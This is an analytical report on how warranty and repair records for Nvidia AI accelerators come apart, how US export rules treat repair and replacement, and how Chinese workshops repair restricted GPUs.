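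Independent refurbishers work outside these records. They buy retired or faulty servers from data centers, leasing companies and dealers, test the parts and sell what works. Third-party maintenance firms service customers' equipment in place of the manufacturer, often with used parts from their own stock. Both businesses are well established for ordinary servers and storage. There is little public evidence of how many AI accelerators they handle, though the number should grow as operators retire large A100 and H100 fleets.

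Once a GPU enters this market, its owner has few reasons to return it to the maker. Nvidia's support ended with the sale. The DGX terms exclude damage from repairs by anyone other than Nvidia or its representatives, and Nvidia's workstation warranty excludes anyone who buys a card used. The new owner can still look up a product's status, because Nvidia's warranty check is open to all users, according to its *Enterprise Support Services*. Nvidia might keep a record of the lookup, but the lookup would not transfer the entitlement or register the new owner.

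Industry standards fill only part of this gap. R2, a widely used certification for electronics recyclers and refurbishers, requires firms to record what they take in and send out and to vet the companies that receive equipment from them. Certification is voluntary, and the most detailed tracking is for devices that store data, such as drives. A GPU module may not count as a data storage device. A refurbisher might then satisfy an auditor with a consignment record for "40 GPU modules, tested", which would do little to help someone trace one serial number. The refurbisher and its auditor also keep these records and do not routinely send them to Nvidia.

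### Where the records come apart

Several different gaps can open even if every company follows its own terms.

Under advance replacement, the new GPU arrives before the failed one leaves, so the operator may hold nine GPUs for eight sockets for a week or more with the supplier's full approval. These extra units are few compared with a large fleet. If an operator with 10,000 GPUs replaced 5% of them a year (a rate assumed for illustration, not measured), and each failed unit stayed on site for ten days after its replacement arrived, about 14 extra units would be there at a time. At 30 days, there would be about 41. An inspector could plausibly check that many by hand if the operator kept a list of them.

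Records are also split between Nvidia and the builder. Nvidia may know the GPU's factory identity, its diagnosis and the registered address, while the builder knows which server the GPU shipped in, the return number and the delivery of the replacement. Even with complete records of its own part of the transaction, either company could be unable to tell which GPU is now in the rack. A reseller or integrator between them adds another set of records. Matching the records requires a serial number in every set, and some claims may include only a purchase reference.

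A failed unit can drop out of these files when nobody sends it back. The supplier may waive the return, the operator may pay to keep the part, or a unit out of warranty may not be worth shipping. The unit then stays in storage, goes to a scrap dealer or is sold locally. The supplier can still close its case because the customer has a working GPU and no money is outstanding. But "failed" often means only that the GPU was too unreliable for a data center. Someone with soldering equipment may be able to buy a failed H100 cheaply and repair it by replacing one regulator.

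Nvidia might catch some missing units through the yearly inventory audit that its larger support contract requires. Customers must supply accurate records and accept on-site audits if Nvidia asks. Few other private arrangements come as close to a regular count of installed hardware. However, the audit exists to find products that the customer has added without paying for support, which would bring Nvidia more revenue. A missing GPU doesn't mean the customer has underpaid, so the auditor has little financial reason to pursue it.

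Spare pools cause a less obvious problem, because a spare belongs to no server until someone installs it. Nvidia sells DGX customers on-site spares, which the customers manage themselves, but the A100 spares in its datasheet are parts such as fans, drives and memory, not GPUs. Large operators that use other builders' servers presumably keep some spare GPUs, since waiting even a day for a courier is costly.

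If the operator near Kuala Lumpur has one such spare, GPU C, the technician can install it within an hour of GPU A failing. The builder later sends GPU B, which goes on the storeroom shelf. The builder's file now shows that B replaced A, so an investigator would reasonably expect to find B in the server instead of C. After a few more failures, the builder's list of what is in each machine may be mostly wrong. The operator can prevent this by recording every installation and removal by serial number, including moves to and from the shelf. None of the return terms described here requires it to do so.

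## What US export rules say about repair and replacement

When a server builder sends a new GPU to Kuala Lumpur to replace a failed one, the shipment is itself a controlled export or reexport. Unless the exemption for US-headquartered customers applies, the sender now needs a license or a license exception. License Exception RPL was written for repairs, but eCFR's *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* does not mention AI chips, so applying it to a GPU takes some interpretation.

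### Parts, serviced units and whole replacements

The conditions depend on what the supplier is sending. Paragraph (a) covers a part sent to repair equipment that stays where it is. Paragraph (b)(2) covers a unit being returned to its owner after servicing elsewhere, and paragraph (b)(3) covers a different unit sent to replace a defective one.

| Condition | Replacement part (a) | Serviced unit going back (b)(2) | Whole-unit replacement (b)(3) |
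|---|---|---|---|
| Original export | Lawful, with its conditions respected | Lawful (mostly implied) | Made under a license or other authorization |
| Quantity | One for one | The same unit returns | Only to replace a defective or unusable item |
| Better performance | No | No | No |
| Worn-out items | Allowed | Overhaul allowed | Not allowed |
| Stock held abroad | Only to refill authorized spares | Not applicable | Not allowed |
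| Old item | Destroy or return | Not applicable | Destroy or return |
| Price | No rule | No rule | Free, except transport and labor |

A GPU module in an eight-GPU server probably counts as a part. Paragraph (a) covers subassemblies, such as a printed circuit board with components mounted on it, but excludes major subsystems made up of several subassemblies. A tray of eight GPU modules may be such a subsystem. If so, its supplier would have to use paragraph (b)(3), which requires that the item was originally exported "in its present form". A tray that left the factory inside a complete server arguably doesn't meet that requirement.

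The servicing provision appears to authorize only the return trip. An operator in Malaysia could not use it to send a broken H100 to a workshop in Shenzhen, because the outward trip is a reexport to China and needs its own authorization.

### The conditions in practice

Anyone sending a part must either be the original exporter or have confirmed that the original transaction was authorized. A company reexporting a part, for example from Taiwan, must also ensure that the equipment reached its present location lawfully and that its owner still uses it lawfully. Matching a serial number to an old invoice would not establish lawful arrival or lawful use.

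License Exception RPL can cover replacement parts even if the original sale did not require a license. Bureau of Industry and Security guidance on RPL, written for exporters of equipment such as valves and pumps, gives the example of an exporter that sent pumps and spare impellers to South America in 2004 without needing a license and can still send replacement impellers under the exception.

The same guidance measures improvement by the criteria in the control list. A part that raises a pump's flow from 20 to 22 cubic metres an hour can qualify if the pump's design allowed for that range, but one that raises it to 60 does not. For GPUs, the equivalent measures would presumably be TPP and performance density. An H100 could not replace an A100, because its TPP is about three times as high. Replacing an H100 with an H200 is harder to judge. They have about the same TPP, but the H200 has more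 and faster memory, and BIS used memory bandwidth as one of the limits in its January 2026 license policy. A supplier that had run out of H100s would be wise to ask BIS before substituting H200s.

RPL does not let anyone build up stock abroad. A supplier may replace a customer's spare only if the original authorization covered spares and the customer has used one in a repair. In the Kuala Lumpur example, the technician installed spare GPU C and put the builder's replacement, GPU B, on the shelf. B lawfully replaces C if C was an authorized spare that came with the server. Otherwise B arguably went abroad to be held as a spare, even though only one GPU was sent for the one that failed. A builder that wants to keep 50 H100s in Singapore for future claims would need a license, or the exemption for US-headquartered companies, to send them there.

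RPL treats wear inconsistently and does not define how it differs from a defect. Paragraph (a) allows a supplier to replace worn parts, but (b)(3) does not allow it to replace a whole unit that is worn out from normal use. A GPU whose solder joints cracked after three years at full load might therefore qualify for replacement as part of a server but not as a card sold on its own.

Finally, the replaced item must be destroyed or returned to an eligible recipient, either before the replacement ships or promptly afterward. RPL does not define "promptly" in days. Keeping an extra GPU on site for two or three weeks during an advance replacement is probably acceptable, but keeping it for a year probably is not. In its guidance, BIS tells exporters to get a statement from the end user on how it will dispose of the old item, but does not ask for a serial number or photograph. BIS also counts scrapping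 or recycling as destruction. This may be adequate for a corroded valve, but a scrap dealer can resell a failed H100 to someone who repairs it.

This condition can override the commercial terms of a return. If Nvidia ships a replacement DGX part under RPL, someone has to destroy the old part or send it back, even if the customer has paid to keep it. A whole-unit replacement has to be free, so the payment could make the shipment ineligible for the exception.

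### The wording on China

The servicing provision sets extra conditions for goods that come for servicing from Country Group D:1 "except the People's Republic of China", a phrase that is easy to misread. Country Group D:1 is a list of countries subject to national security controls, and it includes China. Goods covered by the extra conditions may go back only if the exporter held the original license and neither the end use nor the end user has changed.

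The rest of the section suggests that this does not bar all returns of serviced goods to China. Paragraph (b)(1) authorizes shipments to "any destination", apart from certain military and space items and anything otherwise prohibited. BIS wrote an outright ban for countries that the US designates as supporters of terrorism, so it would probably have written one for China if it had wanted to. The phrase "except the PRC" also appears in the rules for whole-unit replacement, which require exporters to D:1 countries to replace an item within the warranty period or 12 months, whichever is shorter. There the exception only removes the deadline for China, because the surrounding conditions apply to all of D:1.

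The phrase in the servicing provision therefore probably exempts China from the two extra conditions as well. This reading would fit the history of the controls, since the United States began to treat China more leniently than the Soviet bloc in the 1980s. BIS's guidance on RPL does not discuss the phrase, so a cautious company might still want an advisory opinion from BIS before sending a repaired A100 back to Shanghai.

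### Whether AI chips qualify

Under section 740.2, BIS can bar particular goods from a license exception even if the shipment meets all of the exception's terms. In the December 2025 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, paragraph (a)(9)(ii) of that section covers 3A090 and 4A090 items going to China and other restricted countries, or to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever those companies are. It allows only a short list of license exceptions for these items, including RPL. RPL is available in full, while some others on the list, such as the exception for temporary exports, are available only in part.

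The clause on company headquarters affects repairs outside China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that the license requirement, in force since 17 November 2023, applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia therefore needs authorization for a replacement GPU. RPL can provide it only if the original GPU arrived lawfully, so it does not cover replacing a GPU that a supplier delivered in 2024 without the required license.

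Other controls can still block a shipment that meets RPL's terms. Under *Part 736*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), license exceptions mainly lift controls based on an item's classification and destination. Controls on particular users and uses generally still apply unless BIS has written an exception into them. RPL therefore generally does not lift the special license requirements for Chinese companies on BIS's Entity List. RPL is also unavailable if a party to the transaction is on the Unverified List, which names companies whose legitimacy BIS has been unable to confirm.

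The new remote-access rule is also an end-use control. A data center near Kuala Lumpur that supplies more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies might therefore need a license for every replacement GPU, while a nearby data center with other customers could use License Exception RPL.

As of 13 August 2026, RPL had last been amended in April 2024. The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not amend part 740, but two later rules did. BIS's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), published on 14 August, is unlikely to affect GPU repairs. Morrison Foerster report that the other, the November rule on remote access, removed several license exceptions created by the AI Diffusion Rule. Neither their list of main changes nor BIS's summary mentions RPL, so the exception has presumably survived. Suppliers should still check the current text of section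 740.2, where BIS could restrict RPL for AI chips without changing the exception itself.

### The missing records for AI chips

For some goods, paragraph (c) of RPL requires the exporter to keep a repair record that would help establish custody. The exporter must record what it repaired or replaced, the type of repair, the item's location, the recipients' names and addresses, the quantity and the destination country. It must also keep a certification that the replaced item was destroyed or returned.

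These duties apply to equipment for detecting explosives and concealed objects, to its software, and to the "600 series" of military items. They do not apply to 3A090 or 4A090, so a company that replaces eight H100s does not have to keep this record.

Adding AI chips to paragraph (c) would be only a partial remedy, because the paragraph's list does not include serial numbers. RPL already requires serial numbers for another product, certain firearms that enter the United States temporarily for servicing. The importer must give customs officers a full list of the firearms with their makes, models and serial numbers, and the exporter must present the same information when the firearms leave.

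AI chips fall under the general record-keeping rules in part 762, which apply to every license exception. Exporters must keep documents such as contracts, invoices, correspondence and shipping papers for five years and provide them if BIS asks. A supplier using RPL should therefore have evidence that the original sale was lawful and that the customer agreed to destroy or return the old unit. But part 762 mainly covers documents that a transaction has already generated, and it does not clearly require a log linking each replacement chip's serial number to that of the chip it replaced.

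When a shipment leaving the United States under the exception requires an electronic export filing, the sender enters the item's classification number and the code "RPL". BIS could presumably use these filings to count such shipments of 3A090 items. A replacement sent from a depot in Taiwan to Malaysia would not appear in them, because the filing system covers only exports from the United States.

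### General Prohibition Ten

A separate rule, General Prohibition Ten, applies to chips exported unlawfully. Nobody may sell, buy, transport, store, use, dispose of "or otherwise service" an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. No license exception overrides this prohibition.

US export rules cover a workshop that replaces a power regulator on an H100 it knows was smuggled, because the repair counts as servicing. They also cover a courier who carries the GPU and a dealer who buys it for parts, if they know its history. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that a violation has occurred, according to *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025), written by a lawyer who formerly ran export administration at the Commerce Department.

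BIS used to apply the prohibition mostly to companies that had reported their own violations. These companies had to stop dealing with the goods until BIS's enforcement office gave them a waiver. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in breach of US rules. The list put the whole industry on notice, so a mechanic who serviced one of these planes could hardly claim not to know about the apparent breach. BIS warned that "any person anywhere", including in Russia, risked jail, fines or the loss of export privileges. BIS does not appear to have published a similar list of smuggled GPUs identified by serial number.

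In May 2025 BIS applied the same approach to advanced chips designed in China, including Huawei's Ascend models, which it said had probably been made in violation of US rules. Officials later told industry groups that supplying a component for a server containing such a chip, or updating software that supported the chip, could violate the prohibition. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this reading unclear, because the component supplier arguably never services the chip itself. If BIS took the same view of smuggled Nvidia chips, a company that knowingly sold a power supply for a server of smuggled H100s could be liable even if it never handled the GPUs.

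General Prohibition Ten applies to people of any nationality if the item involved is subject to the EAR, unlike General Prohibition Seven, which covers support for weapons programs and military intelligence and applies only to a "U.S. person". Nvidia's chips can be subject to the EAR even though they are made in Taiwan, because US rules extend to certain advanced chips produced abroad with American technology. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule keeps General Prohibition Ten's worldwide scope.

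In the US view, a technician in Shenzhen who has never dealt with a US company breaks US law by knowingly repairing a smuggled H100. This is difficult to enforce because BIS cannot simply inspect the workshop or collect a fine in China. It can restrict the workshop's access to American goods, and US prosecutors can charge the owner, who might then be arrested when travelling. These penalties may matter little to a small business that buys salvaged parts locally. They are a more serious threat to an authorized service partner, a Taiwanese board maker or a courier in Singapore, because their other business depends on American suppliers and customers.

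A repairer's knowledge also depends on the chip. A repairer in China who was offered an A100 in 2023 could reasonably believe that its owner had bought it before the controls, but had much less reason to believe this of an H100. For newer chips, licensed sales since January 2026 may make it more plausible that a repairer did not know of a violation.

### Four chips that need repair

In a July 2025 report on Chinese workshops that repair Nvidia chips, Reuters stated that Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. This is correct for smuggled chips, but appears broader than the text of the regulations for chips that arrived lawfully.

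RPL seems to allow both repair and replacement of an A100 sold lawfully to China before September 2022. The original sale needed no license, and section 740.2 keeps the exception open for China. It should not matter that the chip was made in Taiwan, because RPL also covers lawful foreign-produced items, according to BIS's guidance. A server builder could therefore send another A100, provided that someone destroyed or returned the failed one and that neither the customer nor its use of the server was separately restricted. A depot abroad could also repair the original and send it back, if the reading of the China phrase above is correct. The chip's age may be a greater obstacle than the rules, because standard support on a DGX A100 bought in mid-2022 would have ended in mid-2025, and its owner would probably have to pay for a repair.

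The position was less clear in 2022. In a securities filing on 31 August, Nvidia warned that the new license requirement might affect its ability to support existing A100 customers, and said it was seeking exemptions for this support. In another filing a day later, it said the government had authorized it, until 1 March 2023, to make the exports needed to support US customers of the A100. The government had also allowed it to keep fulfilling A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023. In that filing, Nvidia did not mention an equivalent authorization to support Chinese customers.

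These authorizations do not show that RPL was unavailable once the general rule took effect in October. The government imposed the August requirement through a notice to Nvidia, citing the risk of military use. That made it an end-use control, which license exceptions usually do not override, and is presumably why Nvidia needed specific permission.

It is illegal for anyone who knows that an H100 was smuggled to repair or replace it. License Exception RPL does not apply because the original export, or a later reexport, was illegal, and General Prohibition Ten forbids servicing the chip. A company that discovered such a chip in its depot would need permission from BIS before doing much with it.

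Suppose instead that the owner claims the H100 is still in Malaysia and the supplier believes the claim. General Prohibition Ten would not apply without knowledge, but the replacement would still fail RPL's conditions. Civil penalties for export violations generally do not require intent, so the supplier could be liable if it had no other authorization for the shipment. Suppliers therefore have a legal reason to check where a failed GPU has been, even though RPL does not prescribe how.

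A supplier cannot use RPL to replace parts for an H20 or H200 sold under license if that license required a new license for later replacements, or if someone has violated the original conditions. The January 2026 policy on chips such as the H200, published in the Federal Register, requires the Chinese recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. If the recipient ignored either requirement, it could lose access to replacement parts under RPL, and a supplier that knew of the breach could violate General Prohibition Ten by servicing the GPU.

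The policy also limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the volume sold to US customers for use in the United States. It is unclear whether a replacement sent under RPL would count towards this limit. Without RPL, approval of a replacement could depend on the shipping route, because the looser review policy does not cover a reexport from a depot in Taiwan.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the general limits and sold it in China without a license until April 2025. The US government then imposed a license requirement specifically for that chip, citing the risk of its use in a Chinese supercomputer. This appears to be an end-use control. If so, License Exception RPL may not override it, even for an H20 that Nvidia sold lawfully in 2024.

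The October 2023 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security took effect on 17 November 2023 and stopped normal sales of the RTX 4090, a gaming card, to China. Many Chinese owners had bought theirs before then. Tom's Hardware, citing the Hong Kong technology site HKEPC, reported that in 2024 shops sent cards with minor faults, such as a broken fan, to Hong Kong for repair. Dead cards from Taiwanese brands went back to Taiwan, and their owners received full refunds. Chinese and Hong Kong brands sent dead cards to mainland China for repair and gave refunds only if the repair failed.

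In one case, a customer noticed that the shop had a similar RTX 4090 in stock and asked for that instead. The shop refused because the card was its own stock. After several days of negotiation, the customer accepted a refund and bought an RTX 4090D, a slower version made for China. The replacement was already in the country, so the refusal was about who would pay for it.

Zuhair's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 RMA in China Becomes a Huge Issue* gives a similar account, based on answers Nvidia's regional representatives gave HKEPC. It attributes the refunds to export restrictions that prevented cards that had reached Taiwan from returning to China.

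On its face, RPL would have allowed a Taiwanese brand to repair a lawfully sold card and return it, or to send another RTX 4090 free of charge under warranty. The brands may have read the China phrase as a ban, or decided that the legal risk and paperwork were not worth it for a single gaming card. Tom's Hardware also cites limited stock. The refunds are therefore weak evidence of what the law prohibited. The same caution may explain Reuters' statement, if Nvidia declines to service any restricted product in China instead of checking the history of each one.

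## The repair trade in China for restricted Nvidia chips

Most of what is publicly known about the Chinese workshops that repair restricted data-center chips comes from one Reuters investigation from July 2025, available in full on BNN Bloomberg as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*.

### The Reuters investigation

Two repair firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that around a dozen small companies repaired restricted Nvidia chips. Both said they mostly fixed H100s, but also A100s and other chips. The owners of one firm had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before taking on AI chips in late 2024. They then set up a separate company, which repairs up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, depending on the fault. The other firm switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025. It said it could repair up to 200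 a month, and it charges about 10% of a GPU's original selling price.

The usual services are software testing, fan repair, finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replacing broken parts. The larger firm also advertises a room with space for 256 servers, where it imitates a customer's data center to check its repairs. If every server held eight GPUs, the room could test 2,048 at once, or four months' worth of repairs, so the firm may have left much of it empty or filled it with smaller machines.

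Reuters did not name its sources, who were reluctant to attract attention from American or Chinese authorities. It took the description of the test room from the firm's social media advertising, and its figures for failure rates and server prices from people in the industry. It cites no repair logs, invoices or serial numbers, and quotes no customer. It mentions tenders showing that the Chinese government and military have bought banned Nvidia chips, but does not connect those buyers to the workshops or trace how any particular GPU reached China. The report is good evidence that the trade exists and that at least one firm treats it as a serious business. It is much weaker evidence of the trade's size, because the volumes are the firms' own claims and the count of a dozen competitors comes from two of those firms.

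Some coverage nevertheless gives a national total. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* bases its figure on the larger firm's 500 repairs a month and the count of a dozen firms. Multiplying the two gives 72,000 repairs a year, but this assumes that every firm matches the highest volume reported for any of them. If the two Shenzhen firms worked at their stated maximum and the other ten averaged 50 repairs a month, the total would be 14,400 a year. Both totals are calculated from assumptions rather than measured, and they count a GPU each time it is repaired.

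### How a workshop repairs a GPU

*THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), a film by the American hardware-review channel GamersNexus, gives the most detailed public view of the repair work. It shows a shop in Zhengzhou that mainly repairs gaming cards, using techniques that an H100 workshop would also need, but it does not show an H100 repair. Customers from all over China find the shop through the owner's channel on the video site Bilibili. The shop tests about 50 cards a day, far more than either Shenzhen firm's volume of AI chips. A national total would therefore depend heavily on whether it included gaming cards that people use for AI.

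A technician first connects the card to a test station to see whether it starts and detects all its memory, then uses a schematic (a drawing of the board's wiring) to look for short circuits and broken connections. Schematics for the newest models take a while to reach repairers. The shop turns away Intel cards because it lacks the information and experience to fix them. TechSpot suggests that Chinese technicians who add memory to newer Nvidia cards are probably using information from a 2022 hack of Nvidia, which would also make repairs easier.

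Steve Burke, who presented the film, said in ChinaTalk's *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China* that the processor seldom fails and the usual cause is a transistor or capacitor that costs three cents. Yet the Zhengzhou shop said that swapping the processor is one of its main repairs on cards that have been used for a long time. Both accounts can be true if the shop often moves a working processor off a worn-out board.

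The shop demonstrated such a move on a working RTX 4090 with 24 GB of memory. The board had been through six repairs, which the shop had marked on it in order, and seemed likely to fail again. A technician removed the cooler, heated the board to about 260°C and lifted off the processor, then loosened the memory chips with hot air. Removing a chip destroys the grid of tiny solder balls that connects it to the board, so the staff cleaned off the old solder and set new balls in place through a stencil, a step called reballing. They soldered the processor and memory onto a new board with room for twice as many memory chips, which turned the card into a 48 GB model that Nvidia has never sold. A technician then held a heat sink against the processor and switched the card on to see whether it produced a picture.

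The job took about two hours. The shop reported a 99% success rate for this procedure, and the one attempt GamersNexus filmed succeeded. The marks on the old board were a rough repair history, but they stayed on that board.

A card that starts up may still be faulty. A cracked solder joint can work while cool and lose contact when the GPU heats up, so a careful workshop runs the repaired unit at full load for hours. An H100 module also needs a compatible server to run, which is presumably why the larger Shenzhen firm built a test room.

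### Faults that are hard or impossible to fix

Memory is the main difficulty in repairing data-center modules because it is inside the package with the die. Reuters lists memory repair among the Chinese workshops' services but does not explain how they do it. A repair vendor in Japan advertises in *Datacenter GPU Repair* that it can replace individual memory stacks on the H100 and H200. It also offers to fix failed power regulators and damaged connectors, and to find cracked solder joints by X-ray. Replacing a stack would be much more delicate than the work in Zhengzhou because the contacts beneath it are far finer than the solder balls under a gaming card's memory. The vendor's claim deserves some caution, and it does not show that workshops in Shenzhen can do the same. A workshop that cannot replace individual stacks would have to fit a whole package from another broken module.

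Damage inside the circuit board can also cause a repair to fail. Boards have several layers of wiring, and only the outer ones are easy to reach. Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 4090 gets cooked beyond salvation* describes a failed attempt to rescue a card that someone had already converted to 48 GB. The repairer replaced memory and patched several connections, but buried wiring had failed too. The processor die may still be usable on another board after such a failure. If the die itself is dead, a workshop can't repair its circuits and can only fit another die. Repairers value broken units for parts, because a working die from one and a sound board from another can make a working GPU.

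### Where the parts come from

Parts for gaming cards are easy to find. The Zhengzhou shop buys memory chips online and gets ordinary components from suppliers nearby. A third-party manufacturer supplies the 48 GB boards with the power components already installed. The owner described these boards as very common. The shop also salvages usable components from boards it cannot repair. Customers bring their own RTX 4090s, sometimes 10 or 20 at a time, so the shop does not need to buy them.

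A processor has to come from another GPU or from the factory. Some people evidently remove processors from second-hand cards. Tom's Hardware's *Used RTX 4090 from eBay shows up with no GPU chip* describes a repairer who opened a customer's dead card and found the processor and memory missing. He said his shop received cards like this all the time. The missing parts may have gone into repairs or conversions, but nobody traced them.

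Factory rejects are another possible source. China assembles many Nvidia products that it cannot lawfully buy. One factory told GamersNexus that units rejected by Nvidia's quality control sometimes stay in China, where someone salvages the processor and memory and scraps the rest. Staff at gaming-card factories also described little oversight of rejects. Burke told ChinaTalk that one defective accelerator at a Hong Kong university appeared to have been built from spares or parts of other defective units. This evidence is anecdotal, but if it is right, some GPUs in Chinese workshops have never had a buyer in Nvidia's sales records.

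How the workshops find parts for H100s is less clear. A small supplier can't easily copy an H100 board, and the connectors and power stages have to match Nvidia's design. The workshops probably salvage parts from other H100s, since a firm that handles hundreds of GPUs a month would accumulate many it could not fix.

### Why owners pay for repairs

Nvidia normally replaces a GPU that fails under warranty, usually within three years of sale, according to Reuters' sources. Owners of restricted chips in China generally lack this option, and Nvidia says that using its products without approved support is unworkable. Owners of GPUs on plug-in cards may have a partial substitute. GamersNexus' sources said that such a card could have a separate warranty even in China, while a complete eight-GPU system would be hard to service. They did not say who would honor the warranty, but a dealer seems more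 likely than Nvidia.

Heavy use creates demand for repairs. Some A100s and H100s in China have run around the clock for years, and industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. By that estimate, an H100 installed in early 2023 would first need repair between early 2025 and early 2028. The firm that started repairing AI chips in late 2024 may therefore have entered the business near the start of a rise in repairs.

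Replacement is also expensive. Thubron's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* gives 2025 black-market prices of $45,000 to $53,000 for an H100 and $20,000 to $30,000 for an A100. The larger Shenzhen firm's fee would be roughly 3% to 6% of the price of an H100 or 5% to 14% of the price of an A100. The lawful alternative at the time was the H20, but firms that trained large language models preferred the H100. An eight-GPU H20 server was likely to cost more than 1 million yuan (125,000 yuan per GPU).

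A set of Chinese academic slides about building a physics cluster from cheap hardware, *实验物理垃圾佬的高性能 GPU 集群* (武, 2025), gives a similar price for the A100. It reproduces a letter from a colleague who complained that Nvidia cards had become financial investments. He wrote that quantitative trading firms had bid second-hand A100s up to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) each in November of an unspecified year. His answer was to use ROCm, open software that runs on GPUs from Nvidia's competitor AMD, so repair is not the only way for a Chinese user to avoid these prices.

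According to James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, A100 servers tripled in price in 2026, to as much as $82,000, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. If such a server holds eight GPUs, that is about $10,000 per GPU, well below the 2025 prices for single A100s. The prices may be for different configurations, or sellers may have asked for more than buyers paid. Even at $10,000, a repair at the 2025 rates would cost less than a third as much as a replacement.

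### Which chips the workshops repair

The phrase "banned chips" covers hardware with different histories. Some of it was lawful when the owner bought it.

| Hardware | Lawful route into mainland China | Public evidence of repair there |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ordinary sale until the end of August 2022 | Both Shenzhen firms |
| A800 and H800 | Ordinary sale until the October 2023 rule took effect | No separate figures; may be among the "other chips" |
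| H100 | Practically none before January 2026 | The main work of both Shenzhen firms |
| RTX 4090 | Ordinary sale until November 2023 | Zhengzhou shop, including 48 GB conversions |
| H20 | Ordinary sale until April 2025, then under license | None found |
| H200 | Under license since January 2026 | None found |
| B200 and B300 | None | None found |

The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with the 2022 rules. Reuters' figure of 500 repairs a month covers "Nvidia AI chips" in general, so an unknown share of those repairs may involve A800s, H800s and early A100s that were not smuggled.

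An A100 bought legally in Shanghai in 2021 looks the same to a repair workshop as one smuggled in 2024, so the workshops' H100 repairs are clearer evidence of smuggling.

RTX 4090s are a mixed group too. A buyer who drives around the western United States collecting second-hand 4090s to resell to China told GamersNexus that he paid a flat $2,000 for each. He preferred them to the newer RTX 5090 because Chinese shops could convert them into 48 GB cards. The Zhengzhou shop charges about 20,000 yuan ($2,800) for a converted card, and customers who order several usually put them in servers. Most of the shop's work is ordinary repair, but its conversions therefore meet some of the same demand as data-center chips.

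### Chinese law

Buying, selling and repairing Nvidia GPUs was not illegal in China when Reuters investigated, and traders told Burke the same. Repairing an H100 there does not break Chinese export law, but US rules prohibit servicing a chip that the repairer knows was exported unlawfully. GamersNexus describes the Zhengzhou business as a repair shop that sometimes receives export-controlled cards but does not deliberately take part in a black market.

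This tolerance does not cover smuggling. Hong Kong customs officers once stopped a van carrying 70 smuggled GPUs on the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau, and noted that the offence carries up to seven years in prison. An importer who evades Chinese duties breaks Chinese law even if the GPU is legal to own.

China has also banned the use of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100's, for AI work, according to *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (2026). The ban is meant to push companies towards domestic chips, but demand for the GPUs continued and black-market prices doubled. It is unclear whether the ban affects repair. A workshop might lawfully fix a GPU that its owner is not supposed to use, but it would have more reason to keep quiet about the job than in 2025.

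### Blackwell and licensed chips in 2026

Blackwell chips have reached China despite US and Chinese restrictions. Traders told Reuters in 2025 that customers were turning to the B200, and that an eight-GPU server cost more than 3 million yuan, or about $420,000. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported that by November 2026 sellers were openly offering servers with the newer B300 for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. Other reports describe Blackwell hardware in use in China. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* covers one case, and Haslam (2026), in *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*, covers complete racks in a Chinese data center.

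There seems to be no public account of a Chinese workshop repairing a B200 or B300. Most of these chips are too new to need repair, if the estimate of two to five years holds for them. The Japanese vendor does not accept B200s because they are still under warranty. Owners in China without a valid warranty would need independent repair as soon as a chip fails, so independent repair of Blackwell chips may start there earlier than elsewhere. At $3.4 million for an eight-GPU server, each GPU costs around $400,000, so even a very expensive repair would be worth trying. Complete racks would be harder for a small workshop to repair, because it would need compatible power and liquid cooling just to test a repaired part.

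Some Nvidia chips now also arrive lawfully. In September, *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reported that Nvidia had sent AI chips to China under tightly controlled terms. License Exception RPL might allow Nvidia to service them, but it is unclear what support Nvidia or its partners provide for licensed H20s and H200s in China. If that support is slow or requires sending units abroad, some owners may also use the Shenzhen workshops.

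## What repair and warranty data can reveal about smuggled chips

Estimating the number of smuggled chips from the number of repairs requires knowing how often the chips break, and the available figures for that differ by a factor of about a hundred. When Reuters described the Shenzhen workshops in July 2025, it wrote that the repair trade's rapid growth supported the view that a significant amount of smuggling had taken place. Some of the coverage that followed went further, such as Semafor's *Nvidia repair work reveals China smuggling* (2025), which presented the news as demonstrating "the level of smuggling".

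### How often accelerators fail

The figures differ mainly because they count different events. A GPU may log an error and keep running, crash its job and recover after a reboot, need a new part, or be beyond repair. Companies that train large models mostly publish crash figures, because one GPU's crash can stop thousands of others. Estimating the stock of smuggled chips requires the rate at which chips are sent for repair, and no measurement of that rate in China seems to have been published.

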